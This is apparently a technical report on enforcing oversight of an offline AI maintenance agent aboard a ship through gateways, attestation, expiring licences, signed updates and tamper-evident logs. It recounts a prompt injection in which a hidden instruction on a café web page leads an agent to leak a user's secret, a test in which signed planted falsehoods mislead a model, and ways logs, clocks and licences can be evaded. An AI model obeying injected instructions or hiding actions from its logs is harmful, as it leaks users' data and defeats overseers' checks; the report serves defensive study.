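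The ship could not use Sentry as it stands. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes it as a reference design that requires supported hardware, and HotHardware reports that it is available only on Nvidia's own servers. The workstation also runs both the agent and the model, so there is no network link between them for Sentry to inspect. The company would have to run them on separate computers with the BlueField processor between them. OpenShell could run on an ordinary workstation, but the holder would then administer the software meant to restrict the agent.

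### Monitoring actions and recording disclosures

A gateway has to control every route to what it protects, which is difficult on a shared supercomputer where an agent legitimately uses many files and tools. AEGIS, a system Li and colleagues built for such machines, instead reacts after an agent does something that does not fit its authorised job.

The delay depends on how often AEGIS reports. With a report every second, the delay was about half a second, because the attacks began midway between reports. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. Reporting ten times a second cut the delay to 0.05 seconds and used 0.44% of the processor's time, while reporting every ten seconds raised the delay to five seconds. A leak of 519 bytes is small but could contain a password. On the ship, a single command can move a valve, and AEGIS would report the movement only after it had begun.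 Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not prevent the first step of an attack.

The tests were also narrow. Simpler defences caught at most two of the four attacks that AEGIS detected, but when the team removed any one of AEGIS's four specialised checks, it missed only the attack that check was meant to catch, so a fifth kind of attack might need a fifth check. AEGIS raised no false alarms, but the tests included only 42 harmless actions. By the 3/n rule, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%, or 14 alarms a day on the ship.

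Gateways can control information as well as machinery. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) is about a cloud service that runs an AI agent in a TEE so that the provider cannot read users' data. The agent still has to send search queries and other requests to outside services, and the provider may need some information to investigate faults or abuse. The paper's system, CORDE, applies a rule called "confine or declare". A user's data stays inside the TEE unless the system first records exactly what will be sent, to whom and why, in a log that the user can inspect.

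A second TEE keeps the log. The agent's software sends the data only after this TEE confirms the log entry, so no data is sent if the log is unavailable. The second TEE also holds the key to saved conversations and releases it only to a program with the approved measurement. A gateway on the ship could release the valve's key under the same condition, or record each command before sending it.

Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on 723 tasks involving simulated online services, with an average of 18.5 tool calls per task. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds. The average task took 154 seconds without declarations and 0.44% longer with them. The agent spent nearly all its time generating text, so declarations would take up a larger share of the time with a faster model. All 13,402 requests that reached the services matched entries in the log. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks,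 with or without CORDE.

CORDE does not judge whether a disclosure is acceptable. In a demonstration, a user told the agent a secret, asked it not to share it, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent obeyed and mentioned only the opening hours in its answer. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but it recorded it, so the user could discover it afterwards.

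### Rules inside the accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would move the checks to the chip that runs the model. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI accelerator. This small processor, whose design outsiders could audit, would monitor how the accelerator is used. A secure enclosure would protect both from physical tampering. In a version called the interlock, the guarantee processor would have direct access to the accelerator's data paths, so it could inspect data and instructions and block any that break a rule. The guarantees are flexible because authorised parties could update the rules after the chip was in use.

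On the ship, the guarantee processor could hash the weights as they enter the accelerator and block any file or adapter that the certifier had not signed. This would protect the weights between the disk and the GPU, where the TPM does not check them. The same mechanism could enforce a licence with an expiry date.

The guarantee processor would have difficulty enforcing the limits on the valve. The accelerator multiplies large tables of numbers, and a valve command appears only when the harness interprets the text that those numbers produce. To check the command, the guarantee processor would also have to run or verify part of the harness.

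FlexHEG was originally designed for data-centre chips, mainly to let companies or governments verify each other's claims about AI development. According to a 2025 companion report, which covers options from modified firmware to custom hardware, such mechanisms could be ready by 2027. Nvidia's 2026 platform uses a related idea, an independent processor that the agent cannot reach, but this processor monitors the network and is not part of the accelerator.

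### A model built into the chip

The most rigid design makes the weights part of the chip's circuits. In February 2026, the start-up Taalas presented a chip that runs a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. The company says the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user and that it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months. Taalas markets the design for its speed and cost, not its security, but a fixed model would also be useful to an inspector because nobody could replace the weights by copying a different file onto the workstation.

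The prompt, harness, tools, permissions, manuals and memory could all still be changed. The Taalas chip even allows some changes to the model's own behaviour, because it accepts adapters and lets the user set how much text the model can take in. The adapters and the text limit would need measuring, just as on an ordinary GPU.

The certifier would also have to test the chip itself. Taalas compresses most weights to 3 bits and some to 6, and admits that this lowers the quality of the output, so test results for the standard version of Llama would not apply to the chip. The inspector would also need evidence that the agent had used the chip, because a harness could send it routine questions and pass the important ones to an unapproved model on the GPU. The chip could sign each output with a key stored inside it, but the gateway would have to refuse commands without that signature.

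The developer also cannot retrain a model with fixed weights to correct its mistakes. If someone discovers a wording that reliably makes the model postpone urgent repairs, the company can either buy a new chip or add a filter or an adapter, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the chip was supposed to remove.

### Rules need something to observe

All these mechanisms depend on someone turning an aim into a rule that the checker can apply to what it observes. In ETV Bharat's report on Nvidia's platform, Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called the platform a step in the right direction. But he asked what a good security policy would be, since an agent needs real access to be useful and the minimum it needs is hard to determine. Li and colleagues similarly say that AEGIS's guarantee is only as strong as the profile of permitted actions.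 The table shows how this problem might arise on the ship.

| Aim | A rule that hardware could enforce | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the engine cool | The valve stays between 20% and 80% | A permitted setting at the wrong moment |
| Never postpone an urgent repair | An alarm sounds if a bearing stays above 85°C for ten minutes without a work order | A work order that says "no action needed", or a fault that does not heat the bearing |
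| Use only the approved model | The accelerator loads only signed weights | A changed prompt, tool or manual |
| Keep private data on board | Messages go only to approved addresses | Private data hidden in an ordinary message to one of them |

The second row involves an omission, which is especially hard for a gateway to catch. An agent that ignores a failing bearing sends no request, so the gateway has nothing to refuse. It can detect the omission only if it reads the sensor itself and has a rule about what should happen next. Someone has to think of each such rule before the voyage, much as the certifier has to think of each fault to simulate.

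The last row applies even when the checker sees every byte. Shiina and colleagues point out that a provider could declare encrypted text that only it can read. The log would be complete and accurate, but the user would still not know what had left the TEE. They assume the provider would avoid this because the strange entry would stay in the log, where others could question it.

A language model can apply rules such as "never postpone an urgent repair" without an exact definition, but it makes mistakes. If a guardrail on the ship blocked safe actions as often as Llama Guard flagged safe messages, it would stop about 22 of them a day. The real figure could be much lower or higher, because Llama Guard judges conversations, not engine maintenance. But a crew facing 22 false alarms a day would soon want to switch the guardrail off. The most practical arrangement is probably to let a model judge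 the unclear cases and back it up with fixed limits, as Nvidia did in its experiment.

Fixed limits can also be wrong in an emergency. If a cooling pipe bursts, the crew may need to close the valve completely, but the gateway's rule stops at 20%. So the ship needs a manual override, which the shipping company could also use to bypass an inconvenient rule. The gateway could record each use but could not verify that a pipe had burst.

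## Keeping an attestation valid on a device with no network

When the ship leaves port, the gateway that guards its cooling valve has a correct list of approved software. By day 12, the certifier may have withdrawn the agent's certificate, and the kernel's developers may have announced a security hole. Neither message can reach the ship, so the gateway will keep accepting the workstation's quotes.

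A workstation at sea lacks four things that an outside verifier normally supplies: a nonce, a reliable clock, notice of withdrawn certificates and keys, and current reference values. Without a nonce, a quote that the holder saved on day 1 looks the same as one made on day 20. Anyone with administrator rights can also keep a certificate that expires on 30 June in use by repeatedly setting the workstation's clock back to 1 June. An old list of reference values still approves the kernel with the security hole and rejects the patched one.

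### A verifier on board

A second device on the ship could do the verifier's work instead. The gateway already does this before every command. A smart card would be cheaper, and it can generate a nonce, check the signature on a quote and release a key that the agent needs. But it usually has no battery, and therefore no clock, and its memory can hold only a few approved hashes.

Both devices stay with the holder, and their lists are as old as the workstation's, so they can supply the missing nonces but not recent revocations or reference values. An inspector's handheld computer has the correct time, the latest revocations and current reference values, but it is available only while the inspector is aboard. The verifier's software also has to handle the nonce correctly. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a weakness in how an open-source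 verifier does this.

The handheld's main limitation is the month between visits. As *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains, an attestation describes a device's software only at the moment the device computes it. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) offers RATA, a remedy for small devices. The hardware keeps a marker of the last change to program memory. No software can write to this marker, and every attestation includes it.

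One version of RATA needs no clock because it uses the verifier's challenges as dates. Suppose the inspector sends the number 5531 at departure, just after someone installed the software, and 8207 on the ship's return. If no one has written to the program memory in between, the marker still reads 5531. If anyone has changed the program, even if they later changed it back, the hardware replaces the marker with 8207. The inspector knows when each number was sent, so the marker shows whether the last change came before or after departure.

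This would catch a holder who ran an altered agent for 29 days and restored the approved one on the last night. But it requires special hardware and a program that stays in one fixed region of memory. An ordinary workstation constantly loads programs from disk into memory, which would keep changing the marker, so the inspector would have to make do with the TPM's restart count.

### Timestamps, epochs and counters

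Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to show that evidence is recent: nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers. With a timestamp, the device adds the current time to its signed evidence, and the verifier compares that time with its own clock. Nobody has to send the device a question first, but the two clocks must agree, and the holder must not be able to change the device's clock.

An epoch identifier is a number that a trusted source sends to all devices and verifiers at regular intervals. Each device includes the latest number in its evidence. One message can serve a whole fleet, and no ship has to reply, so this method could work over a one-way radio broadcast. If an office ashore broadcast a new random number every day, a quote containing day 12's number could not have been made before day 12.

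The quote could have been made later than day 12, however, because the holder could write down that day's number and use it in a quote made on day 29. Showing that the quote existed on day 12 requires either sending a copy off the ship or dating the quote with a clock that the holder cannot change.

The TPM has a clock that partly meets this need. It counts milliseconds while the chip has power, and software can move it forward but not back. The holder can still stop it by switching the workstation off. A 30-day permit measured by this clock therefore covers 30 days of running time, which might be spread over three months. That is tolerable if the permit is meant to limit the agent's work, since the agent does nothing while the machine is off, but not if the permit is meant to end on a particular date.

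A device with no clock can build a rough one. In *HYDRA* (2017), an attestation design for small devices, the software regularly saves the time to flash memory. After a restart, it accepts the first request only if the request's timestamp is later than the saved time, then counts forward from that timestamp. An attacker cannot replay a request from before the saved time, but the device cannot determine the date until a valid request arrives. If the device's holder can restore an old copy of the flash memory, the saved time reverts too.

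A ship without a data link can usually still receive satellite navigation signals, which carry the time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns, when discussing how to locate chips, that attackers can fake GPS signals. Authenticated signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo satellites, may offer better protection, but a secure clock near the chip may still be necessary to detect replayed ones. The holder also controls the ship's antenna cable and could disconnect it, so the gateway would have to treat a long loss of signal as a reason to withdraw permission, even though a storm or a corroded plug could also cause one.

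A *monotonic counter* is a number that hardware can increase but never decrease. It doesn't track the date, but software can use it to detect a restored backup. Suppose the agent's software increases a counter in the TPM with every action and writes the new value to disk. The holder copies the disk on day 2, when the counter is at 400, and restores the copy on day 9. The disk now holds 400 and the TPM holds 1,800, so the software can tell that its memory and records are out of date and refuse to start. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) names two systems, TALOS and Keyfort, that have demonstrated protection against cloned devices and restored states.

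### Keys that unlock only in an approved state

With the checks described so far, a failure produces only a bad report, which somebody has to read and act on. With *sealing*, the workstation's own hardware responds to the failure, so no verifier has to be present. The developer supplies encrypted weights, and the TPM stores the decryption key and releases it only if its registers contain the values of the approved configuration. If the holder alters the kernel, the register values change, the TPM does not release the key, and the weights remain unreadable.

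Microsoft advises publishers whose AI models run on customers' own machines to treat the release of weights and keys as a renewable lease. The lease ends when fresh attestation evidence no longer matches the approved state.

Security patches complicate sealing, because every new kernel changes the register values and would lock the weights. To avoid this, the TPM can accept any set of values signed by the certifier. But the certifier's old approvals remain valid, including the one for the vulnerable kernel. To exclude them, the certifier numbers its approvals, and each update raises a monotonic counter to the latest number. The TPM then rejects any approval with a lower number.

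Sealing also stops protecting the weights once the machine has decrypted them. Microsoft notes that without confidential computing along the whole path, a privileged host or an unprotected accelerator may be able to read or modify them. If the agent uses a publicly available model, the holder can also download another copy and run it in any software. Sealing is therefore more useful to the inspector if the TPM seals something an altered agent could not replace, such as the key the gateway requires before it passes a command to the valve.

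### Permission that expires

Revoking a certificate requires a message to the device, but an expiry date takes effect without one. A certifier that cannot reach the device can still grant permission for a limited time and decline to renew it.

The most detailed version of this idea concerns AI chips in data centres. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a form of *offline licensing* that would make smuggled or stolen chips useless. A licence is a small file signed by a regulator. It names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip's firmware handles it as follows:

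1. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, the firmware looks for an unused licence in memory. If it finds none, the chip reports this and does no computation.
2. The firmware checks that the licence names this chip, that its serial number is higher than that of any licence used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. It records the serial number in memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite, and adds the allowance to a meter.
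4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware returns to step 1.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use it up in 7.7 days. Since the meter counts cycles rather than days, nobody can extend a licence by changing the date. For chips without a network connection, the owner could email the device numbers to the regulator and carry the licences back by hand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a system that would let governments pause AI development by withholding renewals, also allows for delivery on physical media.

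The design has several weaknesses. An owner could save up licences and keep using the chip for months after the regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand an attestation that the owner has used the earlier licences before issuing more. The unused part of a licence is lost when the chip loses power. A chip may also have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of the permanent memory best suited to recording used licences, which limits how many licences it can accept in its lifetime. Someone with the right equipment could also physically attack the meter or the halting mechanism.

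### What exists so far

Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and that the first deployment could follow within a year. Two years later, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still listed on-chip metering and hardware off-switches among mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have the feature. O'Gara and colleagues identify one similar commercial system, Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock extra functions in a processor. It shows that a chip can enforce a licence, although its purpose is to sell features rather than to restrain a dangerous agent.

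In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) has since proposed a sturdier design, which has not been built either. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling circuitry the chip needs to work. Ten thousand blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each block generates its own nonce and accepts only a licence signed for that nonce, so nobody can stockpile licences.

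On a ship, this strength is a drawback. The allowance in every block resets to zero when the power goes off, so one blackout on day 5 would leave the chip unusable until new licences arrived. Spare licences kept on board would not work, because the chip would generate new nonces after the restart. For emergencies, Petrie suggests delivering licences by satellite link or on physically transported storage devices, and making licences last for days so that there is time to arrange delivery. The 2024 design allows spare licences on board, but the holder can still use them after a revocation.

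Both designs license a chip, which could then run any agent. Withdrawing a single agent requires a licence that names it. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes such a licence in theory. The licence specifies a model, a computing budget, a time window and a policy, and the chip imposes a maximum that even a properly signed licence cannot exceed. The device enforces these limits offline, while people elsewhere decide whether the agent has done harm and whether to renew its licence. Those decisions need human judgement, and whoever holds the signing key has the power to make them.

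### How long a licence should last

If the certifier discovers a dangerous fault and withdraws its approval at the end of day 1, the agent can continue until its current licence expires. The length of the licence therefore determines how much damage the agent can still do. The table assumes that the agent takes 200 actions a day and that each licence expires on a set date.

| Length of licence | Actions after a withdrawal at the end of day 1 | Average if the withdrawal may come at any time | Renewals during the voyage |
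|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5,800 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 10 days | 1,800 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 3 days | 400 | 300 | 9 |
| 1 day | 0 | 100 | 29 |

With a 30-day licence, the withdrawal has almost no effect on this voyage, because the agent can still take 5,800 of its 6,000 actions. A three-day licence cuts this to 400, but the agent will lose its permission mid-voyage unless somebody renews the licence nine times. Putting all ten licences on board before departure does not help, because the holder could use them all after the withdrawal, just like a 30-day licence.

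O'Gara and colleagues list the right size of a licence as an open question, since smaller licences mean more frequent renewals. The right size depends on the ship's communication channel. A single licence with its signature might take 100 bytes, which could travel over a radio link far too slow for logs. But in Petrie's 2025 design, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have to send about 160 kilobytes of nonces and receive at least 640 kilobytes of signatures for each renewal.

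If the ship has no channel at all, the gateway could renew the licence itself every three days, provided the workstation passed a fresh check. This would limit how long an altered agent could work, but an unaltered agent with a newly discovered fault would pass every check until the ship reached port.

The certifier can reduce the risk further by giving different permissions different lifetimes. Reading temperature logs could stay permitted for the whole voyage, while control of the pump might last three days or 50 adjustments, whichever came first. If a renewal failed or a permission was withdrawn by mistake, the crew would then lose only the riskiest function.

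### What should happen when permission expires

A stolen data-centre chip should stop working when its licence expires, but it can be dangerous for an agent that helps run an engine to stop. If the agent stops while it is adjusting a cooling pump, the pump may stay at its last speed even when the engine needs a different one. A crew that has relied on the agent for weeks may also be slow to notice a failing bearing. And if expiry stops the agent, anyone who can block renewals can stop it too. Petrie's list of attacks on a licensing system includes cutting the communication channel and destroying the keys that sign the licences.

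Letting the agent continue with a warning on the screen avoids these dangers, but the expiry date would then give a shipping company that disliked inspections no reason to renew.

A middle course is to degrade the agent, which hardware researchers have mostly taken to mean slowing it down. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) looked for gentler controls in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They simulated an Nvidia A100 GPU and restricted parts of its memory system, such as the size and speed of a cache that all its cores share. Cutting a resource to one eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond. The controls needed negligible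 extra circuitry, though nobody has yet built a chip with them.

Slowing the maintenance agent would achieve little. If an action normally takes one minute, the day's 200 actions take 3 hours and 20 minutes, or 16 hours and 40 minutes after an 80% cut in performance, so the agent could still complete them all in a day. At 1% of normal performance, it could complete about 14, any of which could be a harmful pump setting. Throttling makes more sense against a system that is dangerous because it is fast, such as one searching for software vulnerabilities.

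Taking away some permissions suits this agent better. After its licence expired, it could still read logs and search the manuals, but an engineer would have to confirm each work order, and control of the pump would return to an ordinary thermostat. This is consistent with Microsoft's advice to require independent approval, an interlock or a fail-safe for actions with serious or irreversible consequences. The gateway would have to enforce the reduced permissions, because the holder administers the workstation. The certifier would also have to test the agent in this mode, including the handover of the pump to the thermostat.

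The cause of the lapse matters too. A missed renewal is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since bad weather may have delayed it. A day's warning would give the crew time to prepare. A quote that does not match the approved configuration is much stronger evidence, and in that case the gateway should probably cut off the agent's access to the machinery at once.

### Updates carried by hand

Without a network, somebody has to bring new manuals, revocation lists, reference values and licences to the device on a USB stick or similar medium. A signature shows who published a file, but last year's manual still has a valid signature. An attacker can therefore reinstall an old file to restore an old temperature limit or a software version with a known security hole, which is called a *rollback attack*. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker blocks new updates so that the device stays on its current version.

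The Update Framework (TUF), a widely used design for secure software updates, addresses both. It divides the signing among several roles, so that one stolen key does not compromise everything. One role signs the hashes of the files. Another signs a snapshot, a list of which versions belong together, which prevents an attacker from combining an old index with a new manual. A third frequently signs a short-lived statement identifying the latest snapshot. If the statement expires and no new one arrives, the device can detect that its information is out of date.

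*A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a *manifest*, a signed description that accompanies a firmware update for small devices. Every update has a sequence number that can only increase. The device stores the number of its installed version and rejects anything that isn't newer. A publisher may use the release date and time as the sequence number. The device doesn't need a clock for this because it only compares two numbers. The version that the IETF published in 2022 also has fields for an expiry time and for the versions that must already be on the device.

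Sequence numbers stop rollback but not freezing, where the holder never installs the newer version. If the engine's maker lowers a temperature limit, the shipping company can avoid the extra repairs by not loading the update from the USB stick. A workstation still on version 8 cannot detect that version 9 exists. An expiry date would eventually expose this, but only if the holder cannot set back the clock. The inspector can also catch it in port by comparing the installed version with the publisher's latest.

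### Testing signed updates on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested these checks in October 2026 on a Raspberry Pi 5 with 16 gigabytes of memory. They cut the software off from any network and ran three versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each compressed to 4 bits per weight. The models answered questions using a *knowledge pack*, a signed bundle containing a search index and 950 passages from Wikipedia articles.

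Preparing the passages for the search index took almost 29 minutes. On the same device, checking the pack's signature and hashes took about 4.5 milliseconds, and loading the prepared passages took another 2.7 seconds. A publisher ashore can therefore prepare the passages once, and the ship only has to check and load them.

The researchers then offered the device nine bad packs. They compared a basic check of only the signature and hashes with a layered check that also covered the sequence number, the expiry date, the status of the signing key and compatibility with the installed search software. The table also includes a pack with planted falsehoods, which they tested separately.

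| Pack offered to the device | Basic check | Layered check |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired version | Accepted | Rejected |
| Built for different search software | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key but labelled with the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
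| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Planted falsehoods with a valid signature | Accepted | Accepted |

The basic check accepted six of the nine attacks, while the layered check accepted none and took only 0.02 milliseconds longer. There is little reason to leave out the additional checks, but they are easy to get wrong. The researchers' first version of the layered check accepted the mislabelled pack because it tried every key it had when checking the signature, but looked up the revocation status of the key named on the label. They found the mistake in a review, corrected it and repeated the tests.

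The result also depends on assumptions that matter more on the ship than in a laboratory. The expiry check used the device's own clock. The tests assumed that an attacker could not reset the stored sequence number and that the device received authentic lists of revoked keys. A holder with administrator rights could attack all three unless the clock and the sequence number were in protected hardware.

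To test falsehoods with a valid signature, the researchers chose 30 questions that the 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five short passages that repeated it and asserted a wrong answer. They then signed the enlarged pack with the publisher's current key. The 150 new passages added about 16% to the collection. The model saw three retrieved passages with each question, and on average 2.9 of them were new ones.

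The number of correct answers fell from 30 to zero. The model gave the planted false answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15, and gave a different wrong answer to one.

Checks on the answers themselves stopped only one of the 14 planted answers. One filter blocks the model from answering when the best passage found is not similar enough to the question. The planted passages repeated the questions almost word for word, so they scored 0.80 on average, above the threshold of 0.50. A second filter tests whether the retrieved text supports the answer, which the planted passages were written to do.

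The test was small, and the researchers note that a human editor might have spotted such formulaic passages more easily than a carefully disguised attack. They also chose only questions that the model had previously got right, so the fall to zero does not show how often a poisoned manual would mislead the maintenance agent. Still, the result shows that someone has to check whether a document is true before anyone signs it. For the ship, the engine's maker could require a second engineer to approve any change to a safety limit. The certifier could retest the agent and then add its own signature, and the workstation could reject any manual without both signatures.

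## Records kept on the device and inspected later

Nobody ashore can watch the maintenance agent during its 30 days at sea, but the inspector can examine its work afterwards if the workstation keeps a reliable record. Although this inspection comes too late to stop a harmful pump setting on day 12, it can reveal the setting. A shipping company that expects an inspection also has a reason not to tamper with the agent.

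The record is harder to trust because the holder keeps it for the month. Sokolov compares an agent's own log to a logbook that the crew writes about itself. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Cryptography can give a log on the workstation some of these advantages.

### A chain of hashes

In a hash-chained log, the software stores each entry with a hash that depends on all the entries before it. The calculation is the same as when a TPM extends a register:

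new hash = H(previous hash || new entry)

Suppose again that H divides a four-digit number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts at 00, and the agent sets the cooling pump to 60%, 70%, 55% and 80%. The last column shows the chain if someone changes the second entry to 50%.

| Entry | Original log | Second entry changed to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H(0060) = 60 | H(0060) = 60 |
| 2 | H(6070) = 56 | H(6050) = 36 |
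| 3 | H(5655) = 29 | H(3655) = 66 |
| 4 | H(2980) = 70 | H(6680) = 84 |

If the holder edits the entry but does not change the stored hashes, the inspector's software calculates 36 where the log contains 56. To hide the edit, the holder has to recalculate every later hash, which takes a computer a fraction of a second even for 6,000 entries. The new log is consistent, but it ends in 84 instead of 70. The inspector can detect the edit only with a copy of the number 70 that the holder could not alter.

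*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design DNA, acknowledges that whoever administers both the log and the program that checks it can rewrite the log from any point. The chain then catches only accidental changes and tampering by people with fewer access rights. Adding a secret key to the calculation helps against someone who can write to the disk but does not have the key. On the ship, that protection lasts only as long as the holder cannot extract or misuse the key.

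### Missing entries

Deleting entries from the end of the log does not break the chain. Without the fourth entry, the hashes 60, 56 and 29 still form a valid chain. The chain also stays valid if the software never writes the third entry. The fourth entry then follows the second, its hash is H(5680) = 54, and the inspector sees three pump settings with no sign of a gap.

A hardware counter that rises with every entry can expose the deletion. If it stands at 6,000 and the log has 5,950 entries, 50 are missing. The count alone would not reveal that someone had replaced 50 entries with 50 others. To make replacements detectable, protected hardware can sign a *checkpoint* containing the latest hash and the number of entries. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) uses such checkpoints and notes that they do not cover entries made since the last one. With one checkpoint a day, the holder could remove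 up to 200 recent entries. The holder could also delete the checkpoint, so it has to match the hardware counter or also be stored elsewhere.

A second party can keep that other copy. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system that runs on a separate machine from the agent, provides its latest hash on request so that the operator can store it in an external append-only log. The ship could send this 32-byte hash ashore daily over a very slow radio link while the full log stayed on board.

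None of this recovers an entry that the software never wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because the system can protect only the events that reach it. Finding an omission requires another record, written by something the agent does not control. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a log kept outside the agent's harness exposed all 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a hash-chained log kept by the harness itself exposed none.

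The gateway that controls the ship's cooling valve could keep such an outside record. If the gateway's record has 41 commands and the agent's log has 40, the agent's log is missing one. But the gateway's record does not cover work orders, or a second agent that bypasses both logs.

### Settling the question before opening the log

Zhao shows why the agent's log alone can never confirm good conduct. Two voyages can have identical logs even if the agent broke a rule on one of them, because the log may omit the violation. An inspector who sees only the log has to give both voyages the same verdict, so "no violations" would be wrong for one of them. A violation is easier to establish, because a single authentic entry can be enough.

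The inspector and the company should therefore agree on four things before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records needed to check it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "The agent never postpones urgent repairs" is too vague. A more specific claim might be "From 1 to 30 June, the agent issued a work order within an hour whenever a bearing stayed above 85°C for ten minutes." The inspector could check this against a separate temperature recorder. If that recorder failed for two days, Zhao's method would leave the claim undecided for those days instead of counting them as a violation.

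Records of approval need the same care. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's log contains a user's confirmation of an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one. The log entry shows only that the agent's own software registered a click. On the ship, an engineer could instead approve a pump speed with a smart card that signs the exact number. The signature would still not show whether the engineer understood the consequences.

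### A certificate for each answer

A log can also contain evidence about the machine that produced each entry. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, specify a "provenance certificate" for every answer a local model gives. Each certificate contains the time, hashes of the query and the response, a hash identifying the weights, the device's identity, the degree of compression and the version of the inference software. The TPM signs this information together with its register values, just as it can bind a quote to a single action. A hash chain links each certificate to the previous one.

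An auditor verifies a certificate in five steps:

1. Follow the chain of certificates from the TPM back to its manufacturer.
2. Check the TPM's signature.
3. Compare the registers with those of an approved system.
4. Compare the hash of the weights with the one that the model's publisher has released.
5. Hash the response and compare the result with the hash in the certificate.

An inspector with saved copies of the manufacturer's and publisher's data could do all this offline. However, these steps omit checking the hash of the query, so a genuine answer could appear next to the wrong question. They also omit checking the links between certificates, so a missing certificate could go unnoticed. Both checks would be easy to add.

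The recorded degree of compression matters because the same design would let a hot device switch to a more compressed model while it is running. In Vinjam and Narukulla's indicative figures for a 70-billion-parameter model, going from 4 bits per weight to 2 lowers the MMLU exam score from 78.2% to 74.1%. If the certifier had tested only the 4-bit version, the certificates would show which answers came from an untested version.

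The paper reports no prototype or measurements. Its five-year plan for standardisation schedules working reference implementations for the first year. Vinjam has patents pending on several parts of the wider design. Sokolov tested the central mechanism on an emulated TPM, but not the whole certificate.

### How many entries to check

The inspector probably cannot recheck 6,000 actions during a port call, but can check a random sample. If a share f of the entries is bad, a single random check misses the bad ones with probability 1 − f, and k checks all miss them with probability of about (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

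1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is 95%. The 3/n rule for clean test results comes from the same calculation.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, points out that the chance of finding a bad entry depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the log, as long as the log is much larger than the sample. An inspector could therefore check a fleet with six million entries using the same 300 checks. But the method works only against cheating that affects a substantial share of the entries. The table shows how many checks are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad entry on a single ship.

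| Bad entries among 6,000 | Share | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10% | 29 |
| 60 | 1% | About 290 |
| 6 | 0.1% | About 2,360 |
| 1 | 0.017% | 5,700 |

A sample of 300 entries would almost certainly expose a holder who replaced the agent for the whole voyage, but it would have a 95% chance of missing a single falsified work order. The inspector can improve the chance of detection by checking every entry of the riskiest kinds, such as valve commands and dismissed alarms, and sampling the rest.

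The formula also assumes that a check always detects a bad entry. If it does so only half the time, the inspector needs about 600 checks instead of 300. The holder also has to hand over the log's final hash before learning which entries the inspector has chosen. Otherwise, the holder could correct those entries first.

### Running the model again

The inspector can check an entry by running the recorded input through an approved copy of the model and comparing the output with the log. The inspector has to do this on their own computer, because the holder could have tampered with the workstation.

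An honest entry may still fail to match, because of random sampling and rounding. To repeat the sampling, the inspector needs the *seed*, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Rounding can change the result because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on its design, its software and how many requests it processes together. For example, suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

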